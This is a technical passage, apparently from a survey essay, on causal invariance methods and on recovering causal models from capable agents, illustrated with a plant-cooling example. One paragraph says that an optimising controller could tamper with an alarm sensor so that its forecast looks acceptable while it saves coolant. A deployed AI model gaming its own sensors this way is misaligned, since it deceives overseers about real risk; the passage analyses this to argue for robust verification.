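Suppose environment 2 is a hot summer in which the average load is one unit higher and the operators follow their usual rule. Temperature still rises by one unit for each unit of load, with the same leftover variance, so {L}, {L, V}, {L, A} and {L, V, A} are now all invariant. The algorithm returns L alone and misses the valve, because nothing in the data separates the load's own effect from the operators' response to it. Patel's condition for finding every direct cause requires that each cause's distribution,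 given the other causes, shift in some environment. The valve doesn't meet this condition because the operators' rule, which fixes how V depends on L, was the same all year. An engineer who wants to learn about the valve needs data from periods when operators ran it differently, not just from more years of varying weather.

The shift must also reach the target without being cancelled out, and Patel notes that data cannot confirm that it does. In simulations where the environments failed to meet the condition, Patel's algorithm found almost none of the causes, but it mostly returned nothing rather than naming false causes.

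Small samples can also make the algorithm return the empty set. In the plant, {A} is the hardest false set to reject because its slopes, 0.75 and 0.86, are so close. With 100 independent hours from each environment, the standard error of the difference between the slopes is about 0.06, about half the difference. If the test fails to reject {A}, the algorithm intersects {A} with {L, V} and returns the empty set. With 1,000 hours from each, the standard error is below 0.02 and this is unlikely.

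Patel's simulations show the same thing on a larger scale. They had 1,000 candidate predictors, four of them true causes, and a first stage that cut the candidates to ten. With 500 samples, the test wrongly kept an average of 0.8 of the ten single-variable sets, and the intersection was empty. With 2,000 samples, it kept none of them, and the algorithm found about 40% of the causes and no false ones.

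The result also depends on the test. Peters and colleagues offer two for linear models. The slower one fits a regression to all environments but one and checks how well it predicts the environment left out. The faster one fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in every environment. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example in which the faster test misses a changed slope even with unlimited data. The plant is another example. With equal amounts of data from the two original environments, the pooled slope of temperature on load is 1.5, which is too high by 0.5 in one environment and too low by 0.5 in the other, and the errors have variance 2.25 in both. The faster test therefore keeps {L}, and for a similar reason {L, A}, so the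 algorithm returns only L. L is a true cause, but the algorithm has left out the one variable that the controller can set.

### Deleting genes in yeast

Peters and colleagues tried the algorithm on measurements of the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, where researchers could check its results with later experiments. One environment consisted of 160 samples of ordinary yeast. The other combined 1,479 samples, each from a strain with a different gene deleted, even though each deletion was a different intervention.

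To keep the check fair, Peters and colleagues divided the deletion strains into three groups and used only the two groups without a gene's deletion to test whether that gene affects others. They also left out any strain in which the target gene was deleted, because that is an intervention on the target. For each target, they used a standard regression method to pick ten candidate causes, then ran the algorithm on subsets of up to three.

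A prediction that gene X affects gene Y counted as correct if deleting X moved Y's activity into the top or bottom 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of pairs meet this standard, so a random guess has a 9.2% chance of being correct. Eight of the algorithm's predictions could be checked against the data, and six were correct. The chance of getting at least six right from eight independent random guesses is about 1 in 70,000. Each of the other methods compared got one or two of its eight top-ranked pairs right.

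This is good evidence that invariance finds real causes, but not that the stated error rate holds. Peters and colleagues set the significance level so that the chance of even one false cause would be at most 1% if the assumptions were true, but two of the eight predictions failed. Their possible explanations include curved relationships, hidden variables, deletions that disturbed other parts of the cell, and true effects that the check missed by chance. The check is also less strict than the claim, because it counts indirect effects as correct.

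The results also depended on discarding any target for which no set of predictors fitted reasonably well. When Peters and colleagues relaxed this rule, the faster test gave 21 predictions, of which nine were correct. An engineer applying the method to a plant should probably also make no claim when the fit is poor.

In simulations of 100 kinds of linear system where the assumptions held, the algorithm named a false cause no more than 5% of the time, as promised, while the error rates of competing methods reached 40% and higher. Limiting false causes this strictly made its results less complete. It was best at recovering the exact set of causes in 23 of the 100 kinds of system, while a method that exploits non-normal noise was best in 54.

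### What breaks the guarantee

The proof assumes that S* is invariant and that the test rejects an invariant set no more often than its significance level allows. An intervention on the target violates the first assumption. Suppose the heat exchanger was dirty during environment 2, so that a unit of coolant lowered the temperature by only half a unit. This changes the equation for T, so {L, V} is no longer invariant. No other subset is invariant either, so with enough data the algorithm rejects them all and returns nothing.

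Peters and colleagues suggest a modification for cases where interventions on the target are rare. If we can assume that at most k environments involved such an intervention, a set passes if it is invariant across all the environments that remain after leaving out some k. This requires many environments. With two environments and k = 1, each set only has to be invariant within a single environment, so the empty set passes and the answer is always empty.

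Hidden confounders also break the assumption. The plant's original logs had one, because nobody recorded the load L. Without L, the only candidates are V and A, and the table above shows that none of their four subsets is invariant. The algorithm again returns nothing, which is much better than ordinary regression, which gave a zero slope with high confidence. But if the assumptions are wrong and some other set passes, the algorithm can return variables that are not direct causes. Peters and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, these variables will at least be indirect causes and not effects.

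Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* that invariance still holds when a hidden variable only passes an effect along, as long as nobody intervenes on that variable. For example, if the valve changes the flow of coolant and the flow changes the temperature, the valve counts as a direct cause of the temperature in logs that leave out the flow. In a simulated system with two targets, eight recorded variables and three hidden ones, their version of the method found the right causes in 92% of 50 runs.

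To handle hidden confounders, both papers use a weaker form of invariance, in which only the part of the target that the predictors do not explain must have the same distribution in every environment. That part may be correlated with the predictors, but the changes between environments must not act on the confounder or directly on the target. In the plant, with the valve as the only candidate, we need a number γ for which T − γV has the same distribution in both environments. Setting γ = −1 works, because T + V = 2L + N₃ has variance 5 in both. The valve must be a cause, because T alone (γ = 0) has variance 3 in one environment and 6 in the other.

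γ = 3 also works, with variance 21 in both environments, so two environments are not enough to tell whether opening the valve by one unit cools the plant by one unit or heats it by three. A third environment with random valve settings of variance 4 rules out γ = 3. The distribution of T + V then gives the 9.0% chance of overheating at V = 0, although nobody recorded the load. However, if the alarm is also a candidate, {A} passes the weaker test with γ = 1, because T − A is only sensor noise, and the intersection becomes empty. The search is also slow because ordinary regression can no longer find γ, so the analyst has to try a grid of values.

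Even when S* is invariant, a badly designed test can reject it too often. Patel measured how often this happened with several tests that do not assume a particular form of relationship. In a linear system, one natural-looking test rejected S* 49% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and another rejected it every time. The test Patel chose rejected it 6% to 9% of the time. In one batch of simulations with this test, the algorithm returned an average of 0.38 false causes per run because the test sometimes rejected S*.

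Large differences between environments are informative but leave less overlap. If the operators kept the valve between −2 and 2 and a trial kept it between 5 and 6, no valve setting would appear in both environments. Checking whether temperature responds to the valve in the same way in both would then require an assumption, such as that the response is a straight line.

### Curved relations and changes over time

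The proof does not require linear relationships. For a nonlinear system, Peters and colleagues compare the whole distribution of Y at each value of the predictors instead of comparing slopes. A set S of predictors is invariant if, once we know their values, we learn nothing more about Y from knowing which environment a record came from. Zhang and colleagues list later versions for curved relationships and for outcomes that are categories, counts or incomplete durations.

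Testing is again difficult, because no test of this kind of independence is reliable for every possible distribution. Each version therefore has to restrict the relationships it allows. Nonlinear relationships can also make causes hard to detect. If temperature levels off once the load is very high, data from an environment with heavy loads throughout will reveal little about the valve. Patel notes that invariance may then not be enough to identify all the direct causes.

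The basic method also treats each record as independent of the others, but a plant's temperature at noon depends on its temperature at eleven. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017) adapts the method to records that depend on earlier ones. The adapted method looks for relationships that stay the same over time, including effects within a single time step, and does not require the times at which the environment changed. *Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (Madaleno, Sand and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers have extended the approach to dynamical systems and policy learning.

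Time matters especially for controllers, because they usually react to the variable they control. If the plant's controller opens the valve V when the temperature T rises, the temperature and the valve affect each other. The original method does not allow loops through the target, since the noise in T would then affect V. Recording the order of events can remove the loop. The valve opening at noon depends on the temperature a minute earlier and affects the temperature a minute later, so no variable at a given moment causes itself.

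### The cost of searching every subset

The plant has three candidate predictors, which give eight subsets to test. A plant with 40 sensors would have about 1.1 trillion. In the yeast study, Peters and colleagues reduced the number to 176 per gene by choosing ten candidates for each gene and testing only subsets of up to three. But if the initial selection of candidates drops a true cause, the guarantee no longer holds.

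A cleverer search probably cannot make the problem fast to solve in general. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that it is NP-hard to decide whether a linear system with two environments has any set of predictors with the same nonzero regression coefficients in both. A method whose running time grew only polynomially with the number of predictors could therefore also be used to solve many other problems with no known fast solution, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

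The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a question about invariant sets. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and solving it means choosing true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. There are seven ways to satisfy a clause with three parts, and Gu and colleagues create one predictor for each way, plus one extra predictor for the whole puzzle. They then choose the correlations so that a set of predictors is invariant exactly when it contains the extra predictor and one way of satisfying each clause, with no contradictions between those choices, so finding an invariant set would solve the puzzle.

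The construction gives the searcher the exact correlations, so more data would not help. The problem stays hard even if at most one invariant set exists, and even if predictions close to those of an invariant set are acceptable. But this is a worst-case result, and a real plant may have structure that makes the search easier.

Gu and colleagues propose an estimator that minimizes the ordinary prediction error on the pooled data plus a penalty on each predictor. The penalty is larger for predictors whose relationship with the target varies between environments. The researchers show that this is equivalent to a minimax problem, in which the estimator does as well as possible against the worst case in a range of possible correlations between the predictors and the target. The range is wider for the unstable predictors.

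The version of the estimator that needs the least computation judges each predictor by its slope when used alone, which is reliable if the true causes are uncorrelated with each other. In the plant, the true causes are correlated, and the penalty weights are 0.50 for the load, 0.58 for the valve and 0.12 for the alarm, so the estimator would favour the alarm, the only predictor that is not a cause. Considering larger combinations of predictors makes the method more reliable but brings back the computational burden. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier minimax method, NegDRO, that can handle hidden confounders but requires the whole system to be linear and the interventions to have a particular additive form.

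Bayesian methods replace the accept-or-reject tests with probabilities. In *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) compute the probability that each candidate set is the invariant one, given the data. They prove that the probability concentrates on the right set as data accumulate, and does so faster when the environments differ more. The exact calculation still goes through every subset, so they also provide an approximation for large problems. Zhang and colleagues criticise this approximation because it isn't guaranteed to find the best answer.

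Madaleno and colleagues fit one model with all the predictors instead of considering subsets. They let each coefficient vary between environments and select the predictors whose coefficients are clearly nonzero and barely vary. This is much faster, but it can select effects as well as causes. In the plant, a regression on all three predictors gives coefficients of 1, −0.5 and 0.5 in both environments, so the method would select the alarm as well as the load and the valve.

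The mixed-integer method of Zhang and colleagues still searches over subsets but tries to skip most of them. A subset's score is the sum of the squared differences between environments in its regression coefficients and in its leftover variance, so an invariant set scores zero. For each variable, the method finds the lowest score among the subsets that exclude it. If that score is too high to be chance, every invariant set must include the variable, so it must be a direct cause. In the plant, {A} has the lowest score, 0.023, both among subsets without the valve and among those without the load. Without the alarm, {L, V} scores zero. With enough data, the method therefore returns the load and the valve.

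The solver saves time by computing a lower bound on the score for whole families of subsets and discarding any family that cannot contain a better subset than the best found so far. If it stops early, the bound still limits how far its answer can be from the best. The hardness result still applies, and when Zhang and colleagues studied the related task of estimating the coefficients, running time rose rapidly with the number of predictors. A simpler procedure that adds or removes one predictor at a time gave almost identical estimates much faster, but it cannot prove that no better set exists.

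## Stable in past data or stable under the system's own actions

Tests of invariance compare environments that are already in the data. A safety guarantee also depends on environments that don't exist yet, because the system will create them by acting. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) distinguishes the set of observed environments, ℰ, such as ten countries with data, from a larger set that contains it, ℱ, such as every country in the world. A set of predictors can be invariant across ℰ without being invariant across ℱ, and invariant causal prediction tests only ℰ.

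For a verifier, ℱ has to include everything the system might do. The direct causes {L, V} stay invariant across this wider set too, as long as the temperature equation doesn't change. {L, V, A} also passed the test in past data, but it is not guaranteed to stay invariant across the wider set.

### Forcing the alarm

The best prediction of temperature from {L, V, A} is the average of 2L − V and A. It is more accurate than the prediction from {L, V} because the alarm carries information about N₃, the part of the temperature that load and valve do not explain.

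Now suppose that L = 2 and V = 0, and the system forces the alarm reading to 0. The predictor gives a temperature of 2, but the true mean is 2 × 2 − 0 = 4, above the limit of 3. The predictor puts the chance of overheating at about 8%, while the true chance is 84%. More data on the valve would not have revealed the problem. An engineer would need data from a period when someone had interfered with the alarm, or would have to know already that the alarm is an effect of temperature.

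This error matters more for a system that optimises. Lowering the alarm reading by one unit lowers the predicted temperature by half a unit and uses no coolant, so a system searching for the action that uses the least coolant while keeping the forecast acceptable would soon find that it can tamper with the reading.

The load-only predictor from the hot-summer data makes the same mistake without any tampering. If a controller holds the valve at 0 when L = 2, this predictor also gives 2, but the true mean is again 4. The prediction is too low because the predictor's slope of one includes the operators' response to the load.

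Which variables a predictor can safely use depends on which variables the system can change. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019) defines a set of predictors, the "stable blanket", relative to a list of interventions. The set contains the target's direct causes, those of its direct effects that the interventions leave alone, and the other direct causes of those effects. If the system can change only the valve, the stable blanket of temperature is {L, V, A}, but it shrinks to {L, V} if the system can also change the alarm. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (2026) extends the idea to systems with unrecorded variables and feedback loops.

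*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) comes closer to the problem of deliberate action by studying a "follower" who intervenes in response to the predictor. It finds that for two common follower objectives, the stable blanket does better than the direct causes alone. This result supports using the alarm, but the more accurate predictor is safe only while the controller has no access to the alarm, as the engineers assumed in the plant's list of permitted interventions.

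### Sixteen prediction tasks

In theory, direct causes are the safest predictors when anything else might change. Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested whether predicting from them helps on real data. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains, such as regions of the United States. They used published research to pick out the features that almost certainly affect the target, and a wider group of "arguably causal" ones. For diabetes, they classed 4 of the 25 features as causal, including education and former smoking, and classed high blood pressure as an effect.

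In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were the most accurate in both old and new domains, within error bars. In seven tasks, the models restricted to causal features did little more than predict the most common answer. In all five tasks with features that were clearly effects of the target, adding those features to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains. Specialised causal methods didn't help either. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt ran it.

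Nastl and Hardt think the theory's assumptions rarely hold in data like these, not that the theory is wrong. They also suggest a simple reason for the result. If domains differ only in how common each kind of case is, the best classifier in one domain is the best in all of them, so there is no reason to leave out any feature.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the three datasets where the causal models had done worst. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income data, were unstable: their relationship with the target changed a lot between domains. For many non-causal features, that relationship barely changed, so the models that used them had reliable information that the causal models lacked. Either the classification was wrong or unrecorded confounders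 were distorting the relationships.

Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation in which the relationship between a group of features and the target reverses in the test data, and the causal model performs better. The simulation is less convincing than the rest of the reply because those features appear in the target's own equation, which makes them causes by the usual definition. The test therefore shows that unstable features do harm, but it doesn't show that non-causal features do.

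Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, offer another explanation, in which domains differ in a hidden confounder and the extra features stand in for it. When nobody records the plant's load, the electricity meter stands in for it in this way. Predicting temperature from the valve alone gives a mean squared error of 3, and adding the meter reduces it to 2.33. If the average load rises by one unit, the errors rise to 4 and 2.78. The meter improves the prediction both before and after the change, even though it doesn't heat or cool anything.

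I find these explanations plausible, and each probably applies to some of the tasks. But we can't tell from the study or the replies what happens under deliberate action, because nobody in these datasets set a feature in order to change the outcome. The plant example shows how much this matters. If the logs again lack the load, we can compare a predictor that ignores the valve with one that uses the valve's true effect of −1. In another plant with the same operators' rule, where the average load is higher by δ, the first has a mean squared error of 3 + δ² and the second 5 + 4δ². The first predictor would therefore score better on a benchmark made of such plants, whatever the value of δ. But this is the predictor that gave a 4.2% risk of overheating for a controller that holds the valve at −1, when the real risk is 18.6%.

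One exception to Nastl and Hardt's main result came in their simulations, where causal features did best when the shift was strong and changed only the effects of the target. Such shifts may be rare between regions or hospitals, but a system causes one when it tampers with an alarm.

A supervised trial of the new system can help if one is possible. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, consider an analyst who has several candidate sets of predictors and a few labelled samples from the new setting. In their example, the analyst wants to predict skin cancer in a population with a different skin tone and doesn't know whether one of the symptoms has shifted. The number of samples needed to choose the right set grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by the gap between their errors,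 and no algorithm can reliably choose it with much fewer. With the plant's alarm stuck at 0 and the operators still running the valve, the errors of {L, V, A} and {L, V} are 1.5 and 1, so a fairly short trial would show that A should be left out. The trial would miss this problem if the controller left the alarm alone until after the trial ended.

### Robustness to shifts of limited size

Ignoring the alarm makes predictions less accurate if tampering is mild or unlikely. When the reading is too high by a constant c, the predictor with the alarm has a mean squared error of 0.5 + c²/4, and the one without it has an error of 1 for any c. Using the alarm therefore improves predictions while c is below about 1.41. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) makes the general point that causal models withstand arbitrarily strong changes outside the target's equation, but often predict less well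 than other models when the changes are limited.

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, turned this trade-off into a method. An anchor is a recorded variable that nothing else in the system affects, such as a label for the environment. It may shift the predictors, the target and even hidden confounders. When the anchor is such a label, the method chooses the coefficients b that minimise

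Σₑ wₑ σₑ²(b) + γ Σₑ wₑ μₑ(b)²

Here wₑ is the share of the data from environment e, and μₑ(b) and σₑ²(b) are the mean and variance of the prediction error in that environment. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary least squares. A larger γ more heavily penalizes models whose predictions are too high on average in some environments and too low in others. As γ grows without limit, the method approaches instrumental-variables regression, which recovers causal effects if the anchor influences the target only through the predictors.

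Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that in a linear system this objective equals the worst mean squared error over an exact class of shifts. A shift v is a list of amounts added to the equations, one per variable, and the class contains every v with

v vᵀ ≼ γ Σ

where Σ is the average of v vᵀ over the shifts in the training data, and ≼ means that the right side is at least as large in every direction. So the class covers the directions in which the training environments moved, up to √γ times their typical size. To see why the equality holds, note that the prediction error in a linear system is a weighted sum of noise and shift. If the two are independent, their squares add up without a cross term, and the worst shift in the class contributes γ times what the training shifts contributed on average.

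Suppose one technician sets the plant's alarm a unit too high, another sets it a unit too low, and each is on duty half the time. Anchor regression then gives the alarm a weight of 1/(2 + γ) and the remaining weight to 2L − V. The results below are for a plant where the operators still run the valve.

| γ | Weight on the alarm | Alarm offsets covered | Worst mean squared error for those offsets | Mean squared error with the alarm stuck at 0 |
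|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | none | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | up to 1 | 0.67 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0.17 | up to 2 | 0.83 | 1.06 |
| no limit | 0 | any | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Forcing the alarm to 0 changes its reading by a root mean square of 2 units, which is within the size that γ = 4 covers, but the error is 1.06, above the guaranteed 0.83. The guarantee fails because the change depends on the temperature. The hotter the plant, the further the reading has to fall to reach 0. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, point out that the equality requires the shift to be independent of the noise. A badly calibrated sensor satisfies this condition, but a controller that reacts to the temperature generally does not.

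The directions of the shifts in the training data matter as much as their sizes. If the environments had differed only in the valve, the predictor that uses the alarm would have had an average error of zero in all of them, and no value of γ would have reduced the alarm's weight below one half. When shifts after deployment go in new directions, the training data may not determine the worst-case error. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) analyses this case.

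A later method, DRIG, covers shifts in how much the variables fluctuate as well as in their averages. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues describe it as taking the error in a reference environment and adding γ times the average excess error in the others. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) replaces anchor regression's linear predictor with decision trees and applies the method to data from intensive care patients.

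*CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) deals with training shifts that are large but uncommon. In one example, 90% of the data come from environments with a shift of size 1 in one direction, and 10% from environments with a shift of size 3 in another. Ordinary anchor regression needs γ = 10 to cover the rare shifts. This also triples the protection in the common direction, which reduces accuracy there. Londschien replaces the average of the squared mean errors with their average over the worst fraction α of environments. With α = 0.1, γ = 1 is enough. For small α, the method protects against the training shifts, their opposites and everything between them, all scaled by √γ.

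Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues also propose a method for data from a single environment. It creates artificial environments by weighting records according to their predicted value. On gene-activity data, combining it with DRIG gave the lowest worst-case error in most settings. But forcing the alarm changes the distribution of the target given all the predictors, which reweighting leaves unchanged.

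### Invariant risk minimisation

The methods so far need variables that someone has already defined, such as load and valve opening. An image classifier starts from pixels, and no single pixel causes an animal to be a cow. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for such data in 2019. IRM looks for a representation φ, which summarises the input, and a predictor w that uses φ and is optimal in every training environment. Among all such pairs of φ and w, it picks the one with the lowest total loss. If cows mostly stand on grass in one country and in city streets in another, φ should discard the background.

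Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version, IRMv1, can miss the invariance even with unlimited data. Because the original problem is very hard to solve, IRMv1 minimises

Σₑ [ Lₑ(f) + λ (d/dw Lₑ(w·f) at w = 1)² ]

where Lₑ(f) is the loss of predictor f in environment e. The penalty is zero when multiplying all the predictions by a constant would not improve them in any environment. This is a much weaker requirement than IRM's, because a predictor can be too high for some inputs and too low for others and still pass.

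In the example, a label Y is either 1 or −1, and there are two clues to its value. The first clue is wrong 10% of the time in every environment, while the second is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. A truly invariant predictor uses only the first clue. Among predictors that pass the weaker test, the one with the lowest loss uses both clues and predicts 0.96 when both are 1. In a test environment where the second clue is wrong 90% of the time, the label is equally likely to be 1 or −1 when both clues are 1, so the right prediction is 0. The two-clue predictor's loss in that environment is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the invariant predictor. More training environments of this kind would not help, because the two-clue predictor passes the weaker test in all of them.

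Even an exact solution to the original IRM problem would not be enough for the plant. If only the valve changed in the data, the predictor based on {L, V, A} is invariant and has the lowest loss of all, so exact IRM would choose it. Kamath and colleagues show that a narrow sample of environments is not, in general, enough to identify what is invariant across a broad class of them, though they also give conditions under which it is.

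Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM), worked out how many environments IRM needs in a model where some hidden features keep their relationship with the label and others do not. If the inputs are a linear function of the features, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more environments than dimensions of unstable features. With fewer, it relies on unstable features. In the nonlinear case, a predictor can nearly satisfy the penalised objective and look almost the same as the invariant predictor on the training data, but behave like an ordinarily trained one on environments far from those seen. If the unstable features reverse their relationship with the label, that predictor's accuracy falls to almost zero.

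*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) confirms that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and that it overfits when there are few environments. The paper proposes extrapolating the penalty beyond the training environments, as if they had been more varied. This may help when the environments differ in the right ways but too little. In the plant, extrapolating from periods in which only the valve changed would produce more periods in which the alarm follows the temperature, so the model would still give the alarm the same weight.

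## Reading a causal model out of a capable agent

The methods so far look for stable mechanisms in records of the environment. An agent that already copes well when its environment changes may be another source, because it must have learned something about how that environment works. The idea goes back at least to 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem". Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that the theorem shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that this function could be trivial. This is much weaker than the common reading, which is that any good controller of a system must have a model of that system.

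Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that chooses almost as well as possible under a wide enough set of changes must have learned an approximately correct causal model. They also prove that an observer who knows all those choices can work out the model.

### The policy oracle

An agent's regret is the expected utility of the best policy minus that of its own. Richens and Everitt require regret to stay low under "local interventions", which replace a variable's value with some function of that value. For example, a local intervention might fix the valve at 0 or add 2 to whatever the load would have been. A mixture of local interventions picks one at random, with stated probabilities.

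The policy oracle is a map from each of these shifts to the policy that the agent would follow under it. The agent knows which shift or mixture applies but gets no chance to practise. The first theorem assumes that:

- The agent makes a single decision, which does not affect any of the environmental variables that matter to its utility.
- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves, so no one policy is best under every shift.
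- The observer knows the agent's utility function and the list of variables. Each variable has finitely many values, and the list includes all common causes.
- The oracle covers every mixture of local interventions on all these variables, and the agent's policy is optimal under each.

In almost all environments of this kind, the oracle determines the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the agent's utility. The exceptions require exact coincidences, as when a variable changes only the spread of an outcome and the agent's expected utility depends only on the average.

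### How a switch gives away a probability

A valve controller affects the temperature, so it breaks the first assumption. A warning system for the plant's staff does not. Suppose it sees no readings and either warns that the temperature is above 3 or stays silent, scoring 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. (Strictly, the theorem also needs the plant's variables rounded to finitely many values.)

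An observer wants to know p, the chance of overheating under do(V = 0). The system stays silent under this shift, which shows only that p is below one half. So the observer uses a mixture: with probability q the valve goes to 0, and otherwise something forces the temperature to 4. The chance of overheating is now qp + (1 − q). The best choice changes when this equals one half, which happens at

q = 1 / (2(1 − p)), so that p = 1 − 1/(2q).

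An optimal system warns when q is below 0.549 and stays silent when q is above it, and putting 0.549 into the formula gives p = 9.0%. Richens and Everitt's algorithm finds this threshold by drawing q at random many times and counting how often the agent makes each choice. Repeatedly halving the interval would be quicker, since ten questions would locate the threshold to within 0.001 and p to within about 0.2 percentage points.

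The same method recovers the graph. Setting the valve to −1 moves the switch to 0.614, which means a risk of 18.6%, so the valve must affect the temperature. Forcing the alarm to different readings leaves the switch at 0.522, so the alarm does not affect it. The algorithm separates direct causes from indirect ones by changing one variable while holding all the others fixed.

It then works backwards from the utility. Once it has the temperature's mechanism, it can use that mechanism to learn about the load. It can hold the valve still, leave heavy loads as they are and set all others to 0, so that the risk of overheating depends on how often the load is heavy. Fixing the load at a single value would erase the distribution it is trying to learn.

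A second theorem allows regret of up to δ. The recovered probabilities are then approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to δ while δ is small, and weak causal links may be missing from the graph. In the plant example, a warning system with δ = 0.05 could switch at any chance of overheating between 47.5% and 52.5%. An observer who assumed it was optimal could put the risk at V = 0 anywhere from 4.2% to 13.3%, a range too wide to check a 5% limit. Getting within one percentage point of the true 9.0% requires regret below about 0.011.

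Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find a near-optimal policy for any utility function over its variables. They conclude that robust agents have "learned" a causal model, but in the sense that their policies across all shifts contain the same information as the model. A huge lookup table of best choices would also qualify, even though it contains no equations.

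### Agents that affect their environment

Richens and Everitt expected their result to extend to agents whose actions affect the environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that it does. But the assumptions are demanding. The workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), requires an optimal agent rather than a nearly optimal one. The observer must also know in advance which variables the decision directly affects, and with what probabilities.

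If the plant controller's decision is the valve opening, the observer has to supply the temperature mechanism, which is the part a certificate depends on most. The observer can avoid this by treating the command to the motor as the decision and the valve opening as its effect, but the controller must then choose optimally even under shifts that disconnect the motor from the valve.

Another assumption is that no single decision is best for every fixed value of the other variables in the utility function. This excludes many ordinary controllers. Suppose a controller loses points for high temperatures and for using coolant. At any fixed temperature, using the least coolant is best, so the assumption fails.

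The method is more informative about effects that take time. For a system that acts repeatedly, the algorithm treats the previous decision as a variable, so it can recover an effect that appears one step later without knowing it beforehand. This works if the environment's mechanisms stay the same over time. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a farm's irrigation system, which seems to have no effect on soil moisture if all the data come from rainy days. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

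### Agents that pursue many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace the many shifts with many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees the state fully and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. On every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

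The observer can then set either-or goals. For example, the agent might have to try an action n times in a given state and, before starting, commit to ending up in a particular next state either at most k times or more than k times. The value of k at which it changes its commitment shows roughly how likely that next state is. If the true probability is P, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

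Suppose a plant in some state has a 9.0% chance of being too hot an hour later if the valve is at 0, and the agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. The formula guarantees an estimate within four percentage points if the agent can handle goals with about 115 sub-goals, and within one percentage point if it can handle goals with about 1,800.

The bound is too loose to be useful for some rare events. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, the bound at n = 1,000 is about 0.0015, which is larger than the probability itself. So an agent can be very capable by this definition and still treat a rare accident as impossible. If the agent pursues only immediate outcomes, its choices can't be used to bound any transition probability, even if they are optimal.

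In experiments, Richens and colleagues found that the recovered model became more accurate as agents learned to handle longer goals, even when the agents fell well short of the theorem's standard. But the model gives only the probability of each next state after each action. It doesn't split the plant into separate mechanisms, so an engineer could not use it to replace the alarm's equation while keeping the temperature's.

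### Good on average

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires only that the agent have low average regret on a specified family of tests, not that it do well on every goal. The agent may also randomize its choices. If the environment is fully observed, the recovered transition probabilities then have a small average error. Nayebi adds that these probabilities describe the effects of actions only if choosing an action amounts to an intervention, with no hidden confounder affecting the choice.

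A low average error can hide a dangerous mistake. An environment with 100 states and 10 actions has 100,000 transition probabilities. If the agent assigns probability 1 to reaching a safe state after one action in one state, but that action always leads to an accident, the average error rises by only 0.00002.

Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of the state. Simple bets on whether an event will happen are not enough for these agents, because Nayebi constructs two environments in which the best bet is always the same although some of the probabilities differ. Nayebi instead has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, which are varied. The odds at which the agent switches give the event's probability, much as they did for the warning system. With 50 different lotteries and an optimal agent, the root-mean-square error is guaranteed to be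 at most one percentage point.

None of this recovers counterfactuals, such as whether an open valve would have prevented the overheating observed in a given hour. Two models can predict the same effects for every action and still differ on such counterfactuals.

| Result | What the agent must do well | What its choices determine | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt | One decision that does not affect the environment, under every shift | Causal graph and probabilities for everything that affects its utility | Variables that do not affect its utility |
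| Ceriscioli and Mohan | One decision that may affect the environment, under every shift | The same, except for the decision's immediate effects | Immediate effects, which the observer must supply |
| Richens and colleagues | Long sequences of goals in a fully observed environment | Chance of each next state after each action | Rare transitions, and causal links within a state |
| Nayebi | Bets about the results of actions, on average | Forecasts that are accurate on average, even with partial observation | Accuracy of any one forecast, and counterfactuals |

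### From a capable agent to a usable model

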